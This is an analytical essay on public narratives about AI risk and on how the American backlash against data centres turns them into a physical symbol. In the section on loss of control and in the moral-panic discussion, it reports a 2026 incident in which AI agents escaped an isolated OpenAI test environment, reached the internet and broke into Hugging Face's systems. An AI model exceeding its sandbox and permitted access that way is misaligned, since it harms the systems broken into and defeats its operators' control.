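# How public stories about AI risks combine and attach to physical symbols

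## Three stories about AI risk and the dispute over data centres

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that people use their minds for, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on models, very large programs that acquire their abilities by training on enormous collections of text and other data. People have warned about thinking machines for about as long as computers have existed, and most of the warnings fit one of three stories: AI becomes far more capable than any human, it takes people's jobs, or it slips out of its operators' control. The stories have separate histories and evidence, and a person can believe any one of them while doubting the others. Since 2025, though, much of the American argument about AI has taken place at local meetings about data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers.

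### The three stories

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who warn of it argue that designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better at it than its makers could design a still better machine, which could do the same, and humans would soon be far behind. Good (1966), a British mathematician, called this sequence an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. In September 2026 two progressive members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of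 them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought "existential catastrophe" the most likely result of the present course. Campaigners can also point to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, in which 73 per cent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll does not measure how likely that is, and its question concerned future AI in general rather than superintelligence.

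The job-loss story is that AI will displace workers faster than the economy creates other work for them. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment that made the Depression of the 1930s look like a joke. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, now makes the case through RAISE US, a non-profit for retraining workers. In *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), she says that unemployment could rise far enough to destabilise the country. In November 2026 her group and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. They attribute the gap to workers who were never hired rather than to layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the researchers'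 caveat that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

Forecasts of the net effect are less dramatic. Employers in a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,500 expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and eliminate about 18 million by 2032, according to The National's *The 15 job roles expected to see the biggest losses by 2032* (2026). But a near-balance overall does little to reassure workers in shrinking occupations. The same employers expect 11 million cashier jobs to disappear, partly because of AI, and they don't expect any similar job in the survey to grow.

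Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, told listeners to expect machines to take control at some stage. In July 2026, by Sanders's account in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), more than 1,000 scientists at the leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. In an example from the same month, AI agents, programs that pursue a task by taking actions such as running code and visiting websites, broke out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sanders's office gave this and similar incidents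 at Anthropic and Meta as its reason for the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The break-in fits the first half of the definition better than the second, because the agents went past their limits but nothing in MeriTalk's account suggests that OpenAI was unable to switch them off. Americans also worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52 per cent to 33 per cent in a Quinnipiac poll that asked them to choose.

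### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. From outside it looks like a large warehouse. The computers run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs power both to run them and to cool them. Many centres cool with water, some of which evaporates. Data centres also take up land and need a high-capacity connection to the electricity grid, and their fans and backup generators make noise. They employ few people after construction ends. Garimella (2026) estimates in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that a campus the size of a shopping mall may need only a few hundred technicians and guards.

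Data centres have long carried the internet and cloud computing, and the United States has more than 4,000 of them, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). AI has increased their scale. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The chips work in step and have to sit close together to exchange results, and they draw far more power than the chips in ordinary servers. Every answer a chatbot gives then takes further computing. Developers have also found that more computing tends to yield more capable models, which gives each company a reason to build faster than its rivals.

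Goldman Sachs put US investment in AI at about $600 billion for 2026, roughly 2 per cent of the country's output, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. One data centre campus under construction in Hutto, Texas, will have a capacity of 600 megawatts, about what half a million American homes draw on average. Cleanview, which tracks the industry, counted plans for 416.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity across the country, against 64.8 gigawatts in operation. The National's *Rage against the machines* (2026), which reports those figures, gives reasons to doubt that developers will build it all. One is local opposition. Another is that more efficient models might need fewer computers, although cheaper AI might also attract more use. Even so, the research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to use about 20 per cent of American electricity by 2035, up from just under 6 per cent, according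 to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

Public attention to data centres began towards the end of Joe Biden's presidency, which ended in January 2025. By December 2025 more than 230 organisations had signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium, a temporary halt to construction (Gurley, 2025). Yet when Pew asked in January 2026, a quarter of adults had heard nothing at all about data centres and only a quarter had heard a lot. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) cites a count by the monitoring group Data Center Watch, which found that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in the whole of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in about the same period. In July the governor of New York paused state permits for the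 largest sites, and in the autumn Loudoun County in Virginia, which has 233 data centres and the biggest cluster in the country, stopped taking applications for a year. In September *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) described a division that cut across both parties.

Data centre construction continued. Cleanview counted at least 64 cancelled projects, compared with about 2,800 in development. In *Five Truths About the Big Tech Backlash*, Bryce regards the opposition as real and important but concedes that it has not yet stopped the expansion.

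### Narratives, frames and symbols

A narrative is a story that people retell to explain events, linking causes, actors and consequences. Mimi Panitch, a city councillor in Holyoke, Massachusetts, tells one in NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026). In her account, technology companies spread social media everywhere in the 2010s before regulators could understand its harms, and the same industry is now doing this again with AI. Whether or not the parallel holds, anyone can repeat it in a sentence, and it gives listeners a group to distrust.

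A frame is a way of presenting an issue that identifies the problem, who caused it and the remedy. Supporters of data centres often present them as a means of "beating China", a frame in which the problem is a rival's progress in AI and the remedy is to build fast. Olson, an interviewee in Fortune (2025), doubted that this persuades people whose bills have gone up and whose children sleep in the basement with headphones on because of the noise. Those people have their own frame, in which rich companies push their costs onto households and should pay those costs themselves. Both sides can point to the same building and the same electricity figures.

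Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide* (2026) recounts how residents of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, where the city had quietly annexed 827 acres of farmland, built a Christmas parade float that showed a proposed data centre as a villain towering over a little house. Political scholars call an object or phrase a condensation symbol when it evokes many meanings and emotions at once. The villain could stand for the power bill, the lost farmland, the secrecy or the technology industry, and the people who built the float did not have to agree on which.

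### Three explanations of the opposition

That ambiguity makes it hard to say why people oppose data centres. Commentators have offered three explanations, each with testable consequences.

The proxy explanation is that people oppose data centres because the buildings stand for AI and its makers. Brookings argues that people direct their views of AI at the centres because they are its most visible form. Some of the language at public hearings fits this explanation. Speakers in New England called data centres "surveillance centers" and complained about millionaires and their profits, which has little to do with water or zoning.

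If the proxy explanation is right, people's opinions of AI and the companies behind it should predict their opinions of a local data centre better than their exposure to costs such as noise and higher bills does. People who dread AI should oppose the centre more firmly than people who like and use it, and opposition should continue even if the developer removes those costs. An AI data centre should also meet more resistance than an identical building that stores bank records.

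Small projects make good test cases because they affect neighbours least. Holyoke banned data centres altogether after a developer proposed a small one that, on paper, would have had no major effect on energy prices or the environment. The ban seems to support the proxy explanation, but Panitch, who filed it, also said she did not want the city to become an "environmental sacrifice zone" and feared that large technology companies would trample over local officials. She may have been thinking of later projects. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council rejected a 27,000-square-foot proposal less than two weeks after the public learned of it, and a crowd outside cheered the defeat of Big Tech. The same vote restored a public park that the city had once planned for the site, so residents who cared only about the park also had reason to cheer.

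The local-cost explanation is that people oppose data centres because of bills, water, noise, land and quality of life. People mostly give these reasons when pollsters ask, as in a March 2026 survey reported in Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026). *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of discussions on the website Reddit, also leans towards this explanation. It treats public opinion as conditional acceptance, which depends on the costs and benefits people see and on the local setting, though it calls research on the subject limited.

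If this explanation is right, opposition should be stronger when a project is larger or closer, and weaker when the developer credibly takes on the costs. It should resemble opposition to a noisy warehouse or a power station, and people should mind a data centre in their own community more than data centres in general. Fierce resistance to small, quiet sites, or opposition that no payment or guarantee could reduce, would count against this explanation.

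Two commentators disagree about what the polls show, though I see no conflict between the findings themselves. Garimella argues that roughly 70 per cent of people in both parties oppose data centres whether or not they live near one, so the opposition cannot be ordinary "not in my back yard" feeling. The Blaze's *What's really behind the opposition to data centers* (2026) also doubts that such feeling is the main cause, but concedes that opposition drops substantially when pollsters ask about data centres as a national issue, which is what such feeling would produce.

 

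Someone who lives fifty miles from the nearest data centre can still oppose building one next door, which is the simplest form of the "not in my back yard" attitude. The useful comparison is between the same person's answers about a data centre nearby and about one elsewhere.

Garimella also reasons that, since the evidence for higher electricity bills is weak, the anger must come from another source. This does not follow, because people act on the costs they expect, and a resident who wrongly expects a higher bill is still objecting to a local cost. Separating the explanations would require knowing what residents think they will pay and whether they change their minds when they learn otherwise.

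The leverage explanation is that people oppose data centres because these are the part of AI they can block. Garimella favours it, arguing that for the first time in twenty years ordinary people control something the big technology companies need, namely land, zoning and permits. According to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*, opponents of AI may have no means of stopping Anthropic from distributing Claude, but they can speak at a city council meeting about new construction. Leverage is an incomplete explanation by itself, because being able to block something is no reason to want to. People also need a grievance, which could be about AI or about noise, so the leverage explanation can be true alongside both of the others.

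Petitions, meetings and votes are better evidence than polls here, because leverage concerns where people act more than what they think. If the leverage explanation is right, campaigns should cluster where local bodies can actually refuse a project, and groups that want to slow AI down should choose these fights deliberately. Opposition to data centres should also ease once people gain another effective way to restrain the companies, whereas it would continue if the buildings were only symbols. Evidence against the explanation would be campaigns that were just as common where officials can override local people, as they did over a giant project in Utah, or groups that disbanded after winning and never showed interest in AI.

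Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) rates the effectiveness of US campaigns against data centres as mixed. It suggests that AI companies would rather argue about how fast they build than about how their products affect teaching, medicine and the law.

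## How separate fears about AI become one story

The three stories about AI are separate predictions, but speakers at public hearings often combine them. When the Holyoke council debated its ban on data centres, Kai Wiswall objected that a data centre "powers the things in society that are breaking us apart", as NEPM reported. Lost jobs, surveillance, social media and chatbots would all fit that description, and listeners could think of whichever worried them most.

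### A shared feeling

The simplest explanation for this is emotional. Psychologists use the word "affect" for a quick sense that something is good or bad. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use this sense as a shortcut, which they named the affect heuristic. For example, someone judging how dangerous and how useful nuclear power is could weigh the evidence on each question, but it is quicker to answer both from one overall feeling about nuclear power.

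The idea would explain an odd pattern in surveys. Very risky activities ought to bring large benefits, since societies tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless. Yet people who rate an activity as risky usually rate its benefits as low. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and microwave ovens, for risk and for benefit. About half of the students had only some five seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. Among them the average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37, against −0.12 among students who could take as long as they liked. (A correlation of 0 means that two ratings are unrelated, and −1 that one always falls as the other rises.)

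To find out whether feelings cause the pattern, they had 213 students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each student's texts dealt only with risks or only with benefits. One text praised nuclear power for needing no imported oil and being able to meet growing demand, but did not mention safety. Texts praising benefits lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies. Texts about risk also changed benefit ratings. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

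This tendency had many exceptions. The texts shifted the rating they aimed at in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 per cent. Texts that played down the benefits of nuclear power and food preservatives also failed to make either seem riskier. Similarly, persuading people that chatbots are useless may do little to make them afraid of chatbots. The basic pattern has still held up. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports a strong negative relationship between judgments of risk and benefit in two later studies with enough participants to detect it reliably.

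None of these experiments concerned AI, and they linked a risk with a benefit rather than one risk with another. But by the same reasoning, if people base every judgment about AI on one feeling, someone whose dislike of it began with a faked video should also find mass unemployment and a machine revolt more believable, without learning anything new about either.

### How closely the worries go together

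If a common feeling lay behind separate worries about AI, the worries would rise and fall together, and surveys find that they do, to a moderate degree. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight outcomes, including losing a satisfying job to AI, faked election videos, scam calls, sentient robots, and robot kittens that teach small children to read. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency, was 0.87, which for eight questions implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two. People who had used a tool like ChatGPT worried less and thought more highly of AI's benefits, as the affect heuristic would predict. But people who dislike AI may avoid using it.

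In *Study Report*, Travis M. found almost the same correlation with a different list of concerns. In October 2025, 403 US participants rated 16 concerns, including job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could account for many answers, found one dominant factor behind about half of the variation. The other half was specific to particular concerns. At a correlation of 0.48, one concern accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another, so many people could fear for their jobs without worrying much about superintelligence.

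Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used a larger and more representative sample of 5,255 adults, whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. The survey asked about six concerns, including job loss, privacy and impersonation, but not extinction. People who worried about one tended to worry about the others, with associations between 0.33 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their pattern of answers, and the groups differed mainly in how much people worried, and hardly in what they worried about. The largest group, with 43 per cent of adults, usually answered "very concerned" to all six questions, and another 29 per cent were even more alarmed. A third group, with 17.5 per cent, usually answered "somewhat concerned" to all six. The remaining tenth gave scattered answers and trusted AI most.

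Some of this agreement may have little to do with AI. Answers to questions that share a list and a scale correlate partly because some people habitually choose the high end. The same survey included three broader questions, on trust, regulation and excitement about AI, with different answer options. Their associations with the six concerns were much weaker, between 0.09 and 0.27. Rafe and colleagues also found that people who worried more about AI saw speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads as more serious. They interpreted this as a sign of a general worldview about risk rather than a feeling about AI in particular.

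In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found one factor for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and another for immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. This conflicts less with a single-factor result than it seems to. Only two or three of Travis M.'s 16 questions dealt with superintelligence or machines taking over decisions, too few for a separate factor to show up clearly. Two factors can also be distinct and still correlate.

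People can tell the fears apart when they use their own words. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports what 330 Americans said when researchers asked what they feared about AI. They mentioned reduced employment 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, and uncontrollable AI 49 times. The surveys therefore support a modest version of the emotional explanation, in which people who are alarmed about one danger are often alarmed about the rest but don't confuse them.

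### One word for many machines

Language also connects the fears. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" doesn't refer to any single class of things. A speaker may use it for a computing technique, a particular model, an app, a research programme, the buildings and chips behind all of these, or a future system that may never exist, and may switch between these meanings without noticing. There is also no agreed test for what counts as AI. Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that the things called AI share an essence, and they attribute much of the category's apparent unity to marketing and habit.

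The word "AI" is vague but still powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix treat it as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling a product AI suggests that it is intelligent, advanced and perhaps independent. Praise or blame for one system can then spread to all the others. Protesters' posters show killer robots, some resembling the Terminator, next to surveillance cameras and statistics on how much water chatbots use. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls.

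Companies also benefit from the loose use of "AI". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that the world will burn far more fossil fuel over the next few years but should "lean into AI" for a sustainable future. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling and materials science are mostly small predictive ones. The large language models that drive the building boom need far more energy and have so far shown little use for the climate. Someone who hears only "AI" will credit large language models with what the smaller programs have achieved.

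*Expert views about missing AI narratives* shows that specialists had complained about "AI" as a placeholder term some years earlier. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that a movement against "AI" treats a mixed collection of products as one powerful agent, and so confirms the picture that the companies promote. They also conclude that any policy meant to govern "AI" as such must fail, because the term does not refer to one thing. As evidence, they cite widely differing legal definitions. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human thinking, while the European Union and the United States emphasise its autonomy.

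The argument is strong for the posters but weaker for the public at large. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that public debate and financial markets mostly use "AI" to mean chatbots and the large language models behind them, which is a fairly definite meaning. These systems also share more than a name, because developers train one general-purpose model and then sell it as a chatbot, a translator, a programmer and an agent. A program that can do a software engineer's work can use some of the same skills to break into a server, so a person who moves from fearing job loss to fearing loss of control may be following a real connection. The argument also goes too far in claiming that policy must fail. Laws often work with loose categories by specifying which uses they cover, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite two examples, a Colorado law on hiring systems and a British one on models that generate images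 of child abuse.

The fears had also merged before computer scientists coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, so the term cannot be the original cause. The Czech writer Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.* in 1920 and took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots sells artificial workers, and its manager promises goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. Human workers lose their jobs and riot, and governments arm the robots, first against the rioters and then against one another. The robots finally turn on their makers and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The same company's product causes first job loss and then loss of control in a single plot.

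### Grievances with a common opponent

Čapek needed a company to hold his plot together, and campaigners use a similar device that sociologists of protest call frame bridging. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drew the concept from fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood groups. Organisers bridge two frames when they connect ideas that are compatible but were not previously linked, so that people who already accept one come to support the other without having to change their existing views. For example, a translator who has lost clients and a homeowner who dreads the noise of a data centre's cooling fans have different complaints, and organisers only need to give them a reason to see both as parts of one problem.

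In NEPM's report, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, connected complaints about lost work and land use by blaming the same companies for both. She said the industry takes from people without benefiting them, then asks them to accept its physical infrastructure "in our backyards". As examples of people it has taken from, she cited artists, translators and transcriptionists who have lost freelance work.

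Organisers who worry chiefly about extinction have a practical reason to link it to other fears about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and partner organisations, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They say this is because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and find nothing in the story that touches their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Similarly, according to Benford and Snow's *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), activists against nuclear weapons in the 1980s weakened their own sense that they could do anything about the threat by stressing how severe and urgent it was.

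The disarmament movement was a coalition whose groups agreed on the danger but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. Opponents of AI differ over the danger, but most can agree to blame a handful of rich companies.

The Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau thought that much of politics works this way. In *On Populist Reason* (2005) he imagines migrants in a shanty town who ask the city for housing. If the city provides it, the matter ends there. If it refuses, the migrants notice that their neighbours have asked in vain for water, schools and clinics. People come to treat these demands as equivalent because the same authority has left them all unmet, though they have nothing else in common. Laclau calls the result a chain of equivalence. It divides society into "the people" and the power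 that ignores them. One demand or name then comes to represent the whole chain, and its own content becomes less definite as it represents more grievances.

Public hearings fit this account well. The New England speakers who complained about millionaires' profits and about surveillance named different problems, but the same few companies can be blamed for both. Laclau's other condition, an authority that leaves demands unmet, is also present. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age group and education level had this doubt, although Republicans were divided. *Conditional Values* (2026) reviews attitude research that connects negative views of AI with distrust of corporations, as one would expect if the opponent matters as much as the technology.

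Laclau's account is an interpretation, and it is hard to refute because it can describe almost any coalition. But observers could check one of its implications. If unmet demands hold the chain together, an authority that met some of them should loosen it. For example, if a state protected households from higher electricity bills, people who care only about bills should leave the coalition, even if others still fear surveillance and superintelligence. People can also direct their anger at someone other than the party they blame. Benford and Snow describe Dutch farmers who blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at their own government. A furious speech to a developer is therefore poor evidence of what the speaker thinks the developer has done.

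### Useless and all-powerful

A coalition against a common opponent can include people who disagree about basic facts. Some opponents of AI think it is mostly hype, a product that does tasks such as translation badly and needs constant advertising. Others expect it to take every job. These views contradict each other, but people who hold them can join the same protest.

The claims that AI works badly and that it will take people's jobs conflict, but less than they seem to, because employers decide on layoffs and can act on a mistaken belief about what AI can do. Luccioni and LaCroix report that US employers cut more than 100,000 jobs in 2026 while citing AI as the reason. They also cite a study in which 56 per cent of companies that announced staff cuts saw their share price fall over the following months. Together, the two claims make a coherent complaint about managers. Bender similarly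 complains that companies force AI into email and search engines that already worked while people lose their livelihoods.

That complaint cannot extend to the loss of every job or to superintelligence, because both require AI that works extremely well. It also depends on evidence that quickly goes out of date. To show that the productivity gains are doubtful, Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24 per cent but took 19 per cent longer with them. The developers used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to the ones companies use now.

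The two camps also need different remedies. Benford and Snow observe that a movement's diagnosis tends to limit the solutions it finds reasonable. If the problem is bad products and opportunistic managers, the remedy is to enforce the laws on negligence, labour, competition and consumer protection, which is largely what Luccioni and LaCroix recommend. If the problem is machines that outperform people, those laws would do little, and the remedies are new sources of income or slower development. A moratorium on data centres can satisfy both camps, since one sees it as a way to end waste and the other as a way to slow AI development. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would divide them, because people who regard superintelligence as a sales pitch would see the ban as Congress endorsing that pitch.

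### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix hold something close to this last view. They call the present alarm a moral panic, a term from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied the 1960s British outcry over two youth subcultures, the mods and rockers. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures denounce a threat to society's values, experts offer cures, and the resulting measures outlast the fear. The target is usually a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses this pattern, because the heads of the companies that make it are among those raising the alarm.

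They see several benefits for those companies. A warning that a technology could destroy civilisation advertises its power. Strict licensing, depending on its design, could keep out smaller competitors. Talk of autonomous machines can also disguise ordinary negligence. They think this happened with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of software. They also argue that debate about a hypothetical catastrophe pushes aside questions about energy, water, labour, surveillance and the ownership of data.

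A charge of panic is hard to prove when the danger lies mostly in the future. Under Cohen's concept, an outcry is a panic only if it is out of proportion to the harm, and nobody can measure the harm of an event that has not happened. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that wanted less talk of doomsday, takes its title from the principle that a large enough possible catastrophe deserves assessment even when the evidence for it is thin. Since the incidents of 2026, part of the danger is also already present. Luccioni and LaCroix are right that OpenAI was responsible for its agents, but the agents' behaviour was still real, and a company can be negligent about a machine that really does exceed its limits.

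The companies' motives are weaker evidence than Luccioni and LaCroix suggest. Good and Turing gave their warnings decades before any AI company had a product to promote. Many who repeat the warnings now want to ban what the companies are trying to build, which would hurt the companies' business. Talk of autonomy hasn't stopped people from suing, either. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe a growing number of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT's design encouraged delusions, suicide and homicide.

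Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one fear about AI crowds out another in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its immediate harms, others saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

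The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points, as one would expect if a shared feeling about AI influenced both beliefs. A similar rise in the third experiment was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The second experiment hinted that existential headlines might distract people from immediate harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

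*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study as proof that the distraction claim is false, but the study proves something narrower. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals believed just after reading a few headlines. Luccioni and LaCroix are concerned with what newspapers print, what legislators spend their time on and how protesters choose their demands. News space, legislative time and protest demands are all limited, so one subject could displace another there even if no single reader worried less about either. Testing that would require counting articles, hearings and bills over several years, which neither pair of researchers does.

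Polls offer indirect evidence that talk of extinction has not crowded out worry about jobs. In June 2026, 71 per cent of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup (2026) put the share who expect job losses within a decade at 79 per cent. Worry about jobs and talk of extinction have grown together, though the worry might have grown faster without that talk.

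## How an abstract danger comes to be represented by an object

The dangers in the three AI stories are hard to picture. Nobody has built a superintelligence, a loss of control would begin inside computers, and a job that an employer never fills can't be seen. Theories from anthropology, political science and psychology describe how a visible object, such as a data centre in a field, can come to represent these dangers.

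### Two kinds of symbol

In *Symbolism*, the American anthropologist and linguist Sapir (1934) divided symbols into two types. A referential symbol is an agreed shorthand, such as telegraph code. A condensation symbol releases an emotion that a person does not express directly. Sapir's example was a neurotic patient's compulsive washing, which looks pointless but, as psychoanalysts interpreted it, gives vent to a strong feeling that comes from somewhere else.

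Most real symbols both stand for something and carry feeling. Spelling is officially just a code for speech, but Sapir pointed out that spelling reform would be much easier if people had no feelings about it.

The phrase "600 megawatts" is close to a purely referential symbol. An engineer and an angry neighbour mean the same thing by it, and either could check it against a meter. "Data centre" also began as a referential term, the technical name for a type of building, but on a placard it can also express resentment of billionaires, fear for a job or grief for a lost field. Sapir thought a condensation symbol develops when its emotional quality spreads to situations far removed from its first meaning.

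Sapir considered symbols most powerful, and even dangerous, when an apparently factual reference conceals the emotion behind them. A resident might quote a figure for water use and sincerely believe that water is the whole complaint, even though the objection gets its force from a dread of AI. The proxy explanation relies on something like this happening, because people who oppose data centres mostly give local reasons. But Sapir also thought that most of the reasons people give for their behaviour may be rationalisations. If so, nothing a resident says could count against the proxy explanation. It is safer to believe people's stated reasons unless their behaviour contradicts them.

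The political scientist Murray Edelman brought Sapir's distinction into the study of politics in the 1960s, focusing on how facts affect each kind of symbol. People can correct a referential symbol by looking at the thing it refers to, but they mostly can't do this with a condensation symbol, because it also evokes feelings and memories.

Edelman's *Language and Social Problems* describes how a passing mention of one part of a set of beliefs can evoke the rest. In one common set, the political system is sound, while in another, officials serve elites and the system exploits ordinary people. If a speaker in Sand Springs mentions that the city quietly annexed farmland, listeners can fill in the greedy company, the compliant officials and the households that will pay. "Beating China" can evoke the first set just as quickly. Edelman thought that both sets exist in the same culture and even in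 the same mind, so one resident may agree with both remarks.

Condensation symbols also supply instant categories and evaluations, as the political scientist Doris Graber observed. Fresno State's *Graber's Condensation Symbols* adds that people can use them to judge events they have little experience of. This would help explain how people who had heard little or nothing about data centres could form strong opinions about them within months.

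### Making AI familiar

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici tried to explain how groups create the symbols whose effects Sapir and Edelman describe. He developed his theory in a 1961 study of how the French public understood psychoanalysis. *Social Representations* (2014) summarises its basic claim that groups work to make unfamiliar things familiar. In a process with two parts, called anchoring and objectification, people turn something strange that they have to talk about into a shared idea that they treat as common sense.

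Anchoring means fitting something new into a familiar category. Few people have a category for a building that runs AI, so they borrow one. Someone who thinks of a data centre as a factory will expect jobs, and will feel cheated on learning how few people work there. Someone who thinks of it as a power station will probably ask about safety and compensation. Mimi Panitch, the Holyoke councillor, anchors AI in social media, so she expects regulation to come too late again. Much of the argument at a public hearing is about which category fits, even when the speakers are quoting figures.

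Objectification turns an abstract idea into a concrete image, metaphor or symbol. Jodelet, in *On structuring and outlining processes in the study of social representations*, lists the three steps Moscovici identified: selection, outlining and naturalisation. These steps might apply to the data centre as follows.

1. In selection, people pick a few facts about AI that are easy to repeat, such as its appetite for electricity and the wealth of the companies behind it. They leave out most of the rest, including how training works.
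2. In outlining, they arrange these facts into a simple picture, perhaps a huge windowless box that draws power and water from the town and sends the profits elsewhere.
3. In naturalisation, they treat the picture as the thing itself. People then speak of AI "coming to" a town whose residents have had it on their phones for years, and a vote against the building can feel like a vote against AI.

This is only a reconstruction, and interviews with residents might show that their ideas developed differently. But researchers have observed something similar with electricity, another network that everybody uses and few people understand. Devine-Wright and Devine-Wright (2009), in *Social representations of electricity network technologies*, asked nine discussion groups in a Scottish town and an English city to draw the network and say what they associated with it. Participants pictured the network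 as high-voltage pylons and other equipment, and made sense of it by comparing it with other networks, such as mobile phones. Their associations were positive as well as negative, so an object can come to represent a technology without turning people against it.

Whether people object to new infrastructure depends partly on how they see the place where it would be built. Bailey, Devine-Wright and Batel (2016), in *Understanding Responses To A UK High-Voltage Powerline Proposal*, held five focus groups in Nailsea, a small town in the west of England. The grid operator planned a 60-kilometre power line nearby, with towers 46.5 metres tall, to connect a new nuclear power station. Residents who saw the surrounding countryside as already full of electrical equipment tended to find the line familiar and acceptable. Those who saw it as natural tended to object that the line would industrialise it.

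Bailey and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a proposed offshore wind farm in North Wales. In Llandudno, which residents valued for its beauty, people thought the turbines would industrialise the area and fence in the bay. In nearby Colwyn Bay, residents who considered their town run-down thought the same wind farm might improve it.

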